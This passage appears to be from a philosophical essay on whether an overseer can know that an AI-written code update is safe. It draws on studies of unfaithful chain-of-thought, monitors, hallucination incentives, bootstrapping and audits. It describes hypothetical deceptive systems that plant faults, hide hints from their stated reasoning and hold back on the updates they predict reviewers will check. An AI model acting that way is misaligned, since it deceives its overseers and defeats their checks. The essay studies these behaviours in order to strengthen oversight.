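| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
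| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently uses information about the language in all four tasks, but only the first two depend on the part of its state that the lens picks out. A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Claude continued a passage and broke the lines at about the right width, no line length appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared in the readout and Claude answered 46.

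Whether the model possessed information about the length as evidence before anyone asked depends on what possession requires. It did if being able to bring the information to mind is enough, but not if evidence has to be in mind at the time. Extended evidentialism is probably compatible with saying that it did, since the length was already guiding what the model wrote.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that models only track which words go together, because that idea doesn't obviously explain why replacing one unspoken animal with another produces the right number of legs for the new one. But a sceptic can point out that using a concept in an inference isn't the same as weighing the evidence for it. The model answered 6 even though the question still mentioned webs, which ants don't spin. This isn't a fair test of the model's judgment, because the researchers held the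 change in place throughout the text, but it does show that the same mechanism will draw a conclusion from a false intermediate step.

The lens is also approximate, according to its inventors, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. They have shown that models infer things from what they read, hold on to the results briefly and use them. That makes it plausible that a system could possess evidence about an update, but the questions in the experiments took two or three steps, while the report on the update would depend on 340 separate findings.

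### Whether stated reasons reveal what drove the answer

The system must also make its report *because of* its evidence. The natural way to check this is to read the system's written reasoning, and researchers have spent several years testing whether that works. They call the reasoning "faithful" if it shows what led to the answer.

In a classic 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them (recounted in Young 2026, *Lie to Me*).

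In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so an overseer shouldn't trust an explanation more because it is long.

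Those were only two models, but Young ran the same kind of test on 12 with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1 again, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. In these cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, the range across models is wide enough to show that unfaithful reasoning isn't a fixed property of language models.

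An overseer who sees only a model's final answer can tell less about what influenced it than one who can also read the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither.

Some influences may take hold before a model has written anything. Researchers can train a "probe", a simple program that predicts something about a model from its internal state. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes applied before the reasoning began were as good at predicting whether a model would use a hint as a monitor that read the full reasoning. Probes applied afterwards did better than the monitor. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness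 Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues follow the internal state through each word of the reasoning with a method related to the Jacobian lens, and train a classifier to detect where the internal state differs from the written reasoning. Engineers could in time use such tools to check what a system's report depends on without taking its word for it. So far, though, researchers have mostly tested simple influences that they planted themselves.

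Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test. Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. The monitor then answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint influenced Astra's answer. The score counts both the influences the monitor detects and the cases where it correctly finds none.

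Monitors that read only Astra's reasoning scored lower than they did with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. Most of the gap closed when it wrote more, but some remained on a set of health questions to which the testers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to support them independently of the opinion. Yet its final answers to those questions acknowledged the opinion more often than the earlier model's did, so this wasn't simply a decline in candour.

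The UK's AI Security Institute found a likely reason why Astra can write so little. It measured the length of competition mathematics problem that each model solves half the time without written reasoning. The length was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data included similar problems. The more work a model can do without writing, the less its writing will tend to reveal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

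### Wrong reasons and missing evidence

The experiments with hints show whether a model discloses what influenced it, not whether the influence was good evidence. If a trustworthy professor recommends option B, her recommendation is evidence for B, and a model that follows it without disclosing it still has that evidence.

Now suppose the overseer's system traces the data from all 340 inputs, finds that none can do harm and reports that the update is clean. When asked why, it cites the tidy coding style. This misstates its reasons, but the report still rests on good evidence, so all five conditions of extended evidentialism can hold. Similarly, an experienced nurse may see that a baby is seriously ill but give the wrong explanation of how she could tell. The parents can still learn from her that the baby is ill.

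A different system reads only the release notes and says so. Its reasoning is faithful, but the notes are poor evidence, so the overseer can't know from its report that the update is clean.

| | The report rests on good evidence | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reasons are the real ones | The system traced the inputs and says so | The system read only the release notes and says so |
| The stated reasons aren't the real ones | The system traced the inputs but cites the coding style | The system read only the release notes but says it traced the inputs |

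Only the systems in the right-hand column fail to meet the conditions. The low scores in the hint experiments are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that people can't learn from AI systems.

A false explanation can still do harm, because the overseer may start to rely on it. If the remark about coding style convinces her that the update is clean, her belief rests on a bad argument instead of the system's word. She would have been better off with no explanation. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

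False explanations also make it hard to tell which system in the table she has, because two of the systems say they traced the inputs and only one did.

Lumbroso proposes a way to test the reason a system gives for a decision. A true account of a decision implies that the decision would have been different if some condition had been different, and someone else can check whether it would. If the system says that input 212 is harmless because of a length check, an engineer can delete the check and run the system again. If it still reports no fault, either the check was never the reason or the system has missed the fault that the engineer just created. The test shows only whether the stated reason predicts the system's behaviour, and Lumbroso doesn't claim that it recovers what the system computed. The result bears directly on the condition that the source state *p* because of its evidence,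 though passing the test for one input is little evidence about the other 339.

### Why a system might guess

AI systems sometimes state things for which they have no good evidence, a failure usually called "hallucination". Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard it as the expected result of producing text from probabilities. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues gave a more specific explanation that doesn't depend on the sceptical view. They argued that the usual ways of training and testing models reward guessing.

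Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions, guessing on all of them earns about 100 points and produces about 900 false statements, while answering "I don't know" every time earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead lost nine points, guessing would raise the model's expected score only when it had a better than 90% chance of being right.

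The incentive is much stronger for the overseer's system because faults are rare. If developers gave it a point for each correct verdict and nothing for "I couldn't finish reading", then answering "no fault" without reading a line would earn 0.98 points on average. Reporting that it hadn't finished would be the better policy only if they deducted more than 49 points for each wrong verdict. Ordinary training on ordinary updates could therefore make the system behave like Ruth's, which printed a stock sentence when it ran out of time, even if nobody intended it.

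A model sometimes guesses even after noticing that a question may be unanswerable. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) gave models questions that lacked information needed to answer them. A comparable question would be how much change someone gets from £20 after buying three pens, with no price given for the pens. Most reasoning models of the time wrote early on that the question might be unsolvable, then went over it repeatedly and rarely declined to answer. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a model can have evidence that it can't answer a question, written out in its own reasoning, and still give an answer that doesn't reflect that evidence.

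The overseer's company can test for guessing fairly easily by giving the system updates with a large section missing or unreadable and counting how often it still reports "no security fault". A system that has read 420,000 lines and found nothing has evidence for saying that, but if it declares the whole update clean, it is also making a claim about 80,000 lines it never read.

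## Accepting a system's word when the system is what is being overseen

So far the system has reviewed updates that other people wrote. Now suppose that it wrote the 500,000 lines itself and then stated, "this update contains no security fault." The overseer has to judge the system as well as its code, and nearly everything she has heard about them comes from the system.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system is deceptive. A deceptive system plants a fault in the update and always reports "no fault". As in the earlier calculation, an honest system accidentally introduces faults in 2% of its updates, and reports "no fault" for 99% of sound updates and 10% of faulty ones.

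### What the report is worth now

The update can be faulty because the system is deceptive, or because it is honest and made a mistake. Before the system reports anything, the chance of a fault is therefore

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.05 + 0.019 = 0.069, or 6.9%.

Out of 100,000 such updates, the reports would divide as follows.

| | Faulty, reported "no fault" | Faulty, reported "fault" | Sound, reported "no fault" | Sound, reported "fault" |
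|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive system | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest system | 190 | 1,710 | 92,169 | 931 |
| Total | 5,190 | 1,710 | 92,169 | 931 |

If the overseer sees "no fault", her update is one of 97,359, of which 5,190 (5.3%) are faulty. The report now cuts the chance of a fault by less than a quarter, compared with nine-tenths when other people wrote the code.

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from deception, so a better reviewer would barely reduce it. Even if the honest system never missed a fault, a "no fault" report would leave a 5.1% chance of one. That report also increases the probability that the system is deceptive from 5% to 5.1%, because honest systems sometimes report a fault and deceptive ones never do. A report of a fault is as informative as before, and in this example it also shows that the system is honest.

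The 5% is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it.

| Chance that the system is deceptive | Chance of a fault before the report | Chance of a fault after "no fault" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 20.6% |

By Bayes' theorem, a clean track record lowers the chance that a system is deceptive only if an honest system was more likely than a deceptive one to produce it. Suppose independent teams have checked 300 of the system's earlier updates and found no planted faults. If a deceptive system can tell which updates the teams will check, perhaps because they are shorter, and plants no faults in those, then both kinds of system produce the same record. The chance of deception stays at 5%, and would stay there even after 3,000 checks.

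The record is still good evidence of how well the system finds accidental faults, but only 190 of the 5,190 faults that go undetected are accidental.

This is also a problem for Lange's policy of deferring to a good system by default. A system that deceives well need not give the user any of Lange's four reasons to withhold deference. For instance, nobody sees recurring errors, because the system makes its worst ones where nobody checks.

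### Letting the system vouch for itself

An overseer who can't check a system independently might be tempted to use the system's own reports as evidence that it is accurate. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping". In an example from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne trusts her car's petrol gauge without evidence that it works. Each time it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank any other way.

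Vogel used the example against reliabilism. If the gauge is reliable, a reliabilist seems to have to say that Roxanne knows each time how full the tank is. She can also see what the gauge reads, so she can compare the two and conclude that the gauge is reliable. Each step looks fine, but the conclusion is plainly unjustified.

The overseer would be doing the same if she kept a spreadsheet with one column for the system's reports and another for the facts, and filled in the second column from the first. After 300 updates, the system's score would be 300 out of 300. In this example the score ought to alarm her, if every report was "no fault". An honest system would have reported a fault about eight times in 300, and the chance that it would never have done so is about one in 4,700. Starting from a 5% chance of deception, she should now be more than 99% confident that the system is deceptive.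 (A subtler deceiver would raise a few false alarms.)

Stewart Cohen describes a faster route to the same kind of conclusion, which he calls "easy knowledge". In his example, a father tells his son that a table is red, and the boy asks whether it might be white with red lights shining on it. The father replies that it looks red, so it is red, so it isn't white with red lights on it. Likewise, suppose the overseer could know from the report alone that the update is clean. She could then reason that a deceptive system would have planted a fault, and conclude that this system isn't deceptive, even though she had asked it only about the update.

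This is wrong because, on these figures, the report slightly raised the chance of deception, so it can't be what shows her that the system is honest. In this example, only an honest system can produce a clean update, so she can't reasonably be more confident that the update is clean than that the system is honest. She first has to establish whether the system is honest, using evidence from another source.

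The strong form of extended evidentialism seems to permit bootstrapping. Suppose the system is honest and had excellent evidence for every report. Then each report justified the overseer's belief, although she had no reason to trust the system, and she is justified in believing every row of her spreadsheet. A defender could add a rule that nobody may use a source's statements to establish that source's reliability, but would have to explain why the rule holds, since the strong form says that the overseer is justified in believing every premise of her argument.

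The weak form does better, because it first requires that the overseer's own evidence make it reasonable to believe the report. Her evidence about a new system doesn't, so she can't fill in the first row. A harder case is an overseer who has 300 proper checks and adds 700 unchecked rows. On the weak form, she may know that each of those 700 updates was clean, and hence that the system was right about it. She would then seem to have a record of 1,000.

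A defender can answer that how confident she may reasonably be depends on her own evidence, and those 700 rows would have shown successes whatever the updates contained. Her evidence about the system's reliability is still the 300 checks. It is odd that she can know of 700 successes and not count them. But a defender of the weak form has already had to accept that someone can know something and still have good reason to check it, and this looks like another such case.

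Bootstrapping is easy to miss in practice because it is rarely set out explicitly. If the system writes the log that shows how far it read, or summarises its own test results, an overseer who relies on the log or the summary is still taking the system's word.

### Whether the chance of deception is a defeater

Suppose the system is in fact honest and meets all of extended evidentialism's conditions for a source. Can the chance that it was deceptive still keep the overseer from knowing that the update is clean?

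The bare possibility that the system is lying surely can't deprive her of knowledge. Any colleague might be lying, and people learn from their colleagues anyway. Whether she has a defeater depends on her grounds for the 5%. If investigators have caught one in twenty systems trained in the same way planting faults, she has one, much as Persia did when her doctor warned her about her eyes. She has this defeater even though it happens to be misleading in her case. Until something removes it, she lacks knowledge on either form of extended evidentialism, however good the system's evidence is. The system's assurance that it is honest can't remove it, since a deceptive system would say the same.

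But perhaps nobody has ever caught such a system deceiving anyone, and she says "5%" only because she can't rule deception out. Then she has no information against the system, so on the strong form she has no defeater and can know that the update is clean. On the weak form, she also needs some reason to think that the system is honest, and she doesn't have one.

The weak form's verdict is more plausible here because of her job. Goldberg's view that people can lose knowledge through evidence they should have had fits overseers particularly well. A customer who installs the update may never have thought about whether its author was deceptive, and nobody would blame him, but the overseer is paid to think about it. If published test results show that systems of this kind sometimes sabotage code, she loses her knowledge even if she hasn't read them.

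Extended evidentialism at least explains why the overseer gets no knowledge from a deceptive system's word that an update is clean. Such a system has better evidence about the update than an honest one, since it planted the fault, but that evidence counts against what it says. Even if the fault didn't work and the update was clean after all, the overseer's belief would be true but wouldn't be knowledge. So learning that a system has examined every line should reassure her only if she has some reason to think that its report follows from what it found.

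### What oversight requires besides the answer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. Among other things, an overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, and override or stop the system. Article 14 doesn't require her to know that each output is true. She could know from a trustworthy colleague that today's update is clean and still have none of the abilities it requires.

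Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. To intervene, an overseer must understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. The least demanding form of oversight, on their account, is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. It is more demanding for her to detect the system's errors, and more demanding still for the two together to do better than either would alone. Our overseer could take over if the system crashed, but she can't yet detect its errors.

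An overseer can sometimes correct a system she doesn't understand. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine security services using an opaque system that identifies threats. The system flags a man as dangerous. An officer watches the footage, sees that the man isn't carrying a weapon and takes no action. He can correct the system without knowing why it made the mistake, because he can see the man for himself.

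Wood and Rebera also give reasons why a person with the formal power to approve or stop a system may be unable to use that power. She may not understand the system well enough or may be unable to monitor every step, and in high-frequency trading nobody could react fast enough. They recommend developing people's judgment and intuition. This is reasonable advice for the officer, who often sees how things turn out, but it helps an overseer of long updates less, because she seldom finds out which ones were faulty and so has little to train her intuition on.

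In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to the broader ends of mathematics, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express. He also posed a thought experiment, which Hullman (2026) recounts in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, about how comfortable people would be taking a cancer treatment produced by an AI system if no human understood how the system found it. The treatment in the thought experiment has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval.

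In *Terrence Tao does not understand cancer medicine*, the oncologist Prasad argues that if a drug's trial was positive, every patient would want it and every doctor would give it, even if nobody understood how it worked. He points out that doctors already use cancer drugs they don't fully understand, and that nobody knows how the anaesthetic sevoflurane makes people unconscious, though he wouldn't want an operation without it.

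Prasad is right that people can know a treatment works without understanding why, as they do with aspirin. His anaesthetic example also shows that correction doesn't always require that understanding. The anaesthetist can't explain how the gas works, but she can watch the patient's breathing and blood pressure and adjust the dose.

Yet some of his other examples show how understanding helps to extend evidence to new cases. He says nobody has a theory that explains everywhere the cancer drug ibrutinib works and everywhere it doesn't. Without one, success in one cancer is little evidence that the drug will work in another. He also says that patients will want a drug that has passed a phase 3 trial in a different tumour if there is a compelling account of how it works. The overseer has the same difficulty extending evidence when she uses the system's record on short updates to judge a long one.

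Hullman thinks that people who defend understanding as a valuable state of mind will lose this argument, because such a state looks optional next to a cure. She worries about what happens when something goes wrong. She reads Tao's case as one that depends on the possibility that the AI passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. She stresses accountability, meaning that someone can answer for a claim, describe its basis and respond to challenges. If a paper's authors can't explain its claims, there is nobody to consult when the claims fail.

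On this second reading, Prasad answers in *Can AI 'hack' a cancer clinical trial* that cheating is possible but doesn't require AI. One method he describes is to measure how long patients live without their cancer getting worse, and to use a drug so toxic that the sicker ones skip their scans. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients get worse within six months, with or without the drug. If 20 of the 40 who get worse on the drug are too ill to attend their scans and the analysts leave them out, the trial records that 20 of the remaining 80 got worse. The rate appears to be 25% with the drug and 40% without it, even though the drug did nothing to slow the cancer.

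People already cheat in this way, which is a reason to improve trials and hardly a reason to worry less about systems that might do it too. Prasad adds that most patients would take the drug anyway. They might well have good reason to, since someone dying of cancer may have little to lose, but they still wouldn't know that it works.

A drug trial gives knowledge because the drug's designer normally can't decide which patients survive. If the designer can influence the result, the trial is no longer independent, and the patients are in the same position as an overseer whose system reviews its own code. Hullman's response therefore seems the most useful of the three for oversight, though accountability doesn't replace independent testing. A designer who can explain her drug perfectly may still be wrong about it, and a good trial would reveal the mistake.

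### What people do when they can see the evidence

If the problem with an opaque system is that people can't see its evidence, developers could show them the evidence along with the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied how people use such evidence. They asked 208 laypeople to assess eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click on two boxes to read the documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim.

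The researchers made half of the verdicts correct and half incorrect, and varied whether the system's certainty was above or below 50%. They also divided participants into three groups. One group read an explanation of the verdict, one read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and one saw only the verdict and the percentage restated in words.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Participants who opened both documents for every claim | 64% |
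| Decisions in which participants said they used the documents | 67.8% |
| Decisions in which participants said they used the explanation | 51.8% |
| Correct AI verdicts that participants chose to use | 73.4% |
| Incorrect AI verdicts that participants chose to use | 35.7% |

Only three of the 208 people opened no documents. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside pages, between 10% and 28% did so. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. But people without a real explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other groups), which suggests that some of the others accepted the explanation as a substitute for reading them all.

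These results are encouraging, but they don't show that access to evidence improved anyone's judgment, because there was no comparison group that couldn't open the documents. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports that participants agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they used the evidence and 64% when they didn't. This may be because people who already distrusted the system were more inclined to read the documents, and participants who reported less trust in it did use them more. Less agreement also isn't always better. Half the verdicts were right, but someone who tossed a coin would also have agreed half the time.

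Even when they could open the documents with one click, people relied on more than a third of the wrong verdicts. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and several participants judged the documents by poor signs of credibility, such as whether they included statistics.

The pilot produced the most relevant result for the overseer. When the researchers first asked people simply whether each claim was true, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to draw attention back to the system. People who could read the evidence themselves hardly needed the system's word. The overseer can't read all 500,000 lines of code, and if a deceptive system chose which lines to show her, it could leave out the fault.

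### From the system's evidence to her own

She can instead get evidence that doesn't depend on the honesty of the update's author, for example by having a second system review the update. Suppose the second system comes from another company, is honest and as accurate as the first, and is no more likely to miss a fault because the first did. If it also reports "no fault", the chance of a fault falls from 5.3% to about 0.6%. If planted faults are harder to find and it misses half of them, the chance falls only to 2.7%. A copy of the first system would add almost no evidence, because a deceptive system's copy would probably be deceptive too.

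The second report is still a system's word, but the overseer now knows for herself that two separately built systems agree, and she can explain why they would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

Random audits test honesty directly. Suppose that after the system submits each update, the company gives it a one-in-ten chance of a full human review, and that reviewers find a planted fault 80% of the time. If the system plants a fault in every update, each fault has a 92% chance of going undetected, but the chance that 30 in a row go undetected is only about 8%. If 30 updates go by and reviewers find no planted fault, the chance that the system is deceptive falls from 5% to about 0.4%. These audits succeed where the earlier record failed because the system can't predict which updates the reviewers will read. She would still learn little from them about a system that was waiting to plant a fault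 in one particularly important update.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, count competence and falsifiability among the properties a trustworthy AI source must have, and warn that critical review by humans may become obsolete as AI systems produce more knowledge. Audits would be an obvious place for that to start, because each one is expensive and someone will propose cancelling them after a few years in which reviewers find nothing.

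Formal proof can go further for the narrow claims it covers because, as with the Riemann hypothesis, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. So the system could write both the code and a proof that no outside input reaches the password store without passing a certain check. Somebody else would have to specify what the proof must establish, though, or a deceptive system could prove something true that didn't rule out the fault in its code.

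The overseer can tell how much she relies on her own evidence rather than the system's by asking what would change if she learned that the system was deceptive. If she had accepted its word, she would have to withdraw the update, but if she had a checked proof that outside input can't reach the password store, she would still know that it can't.
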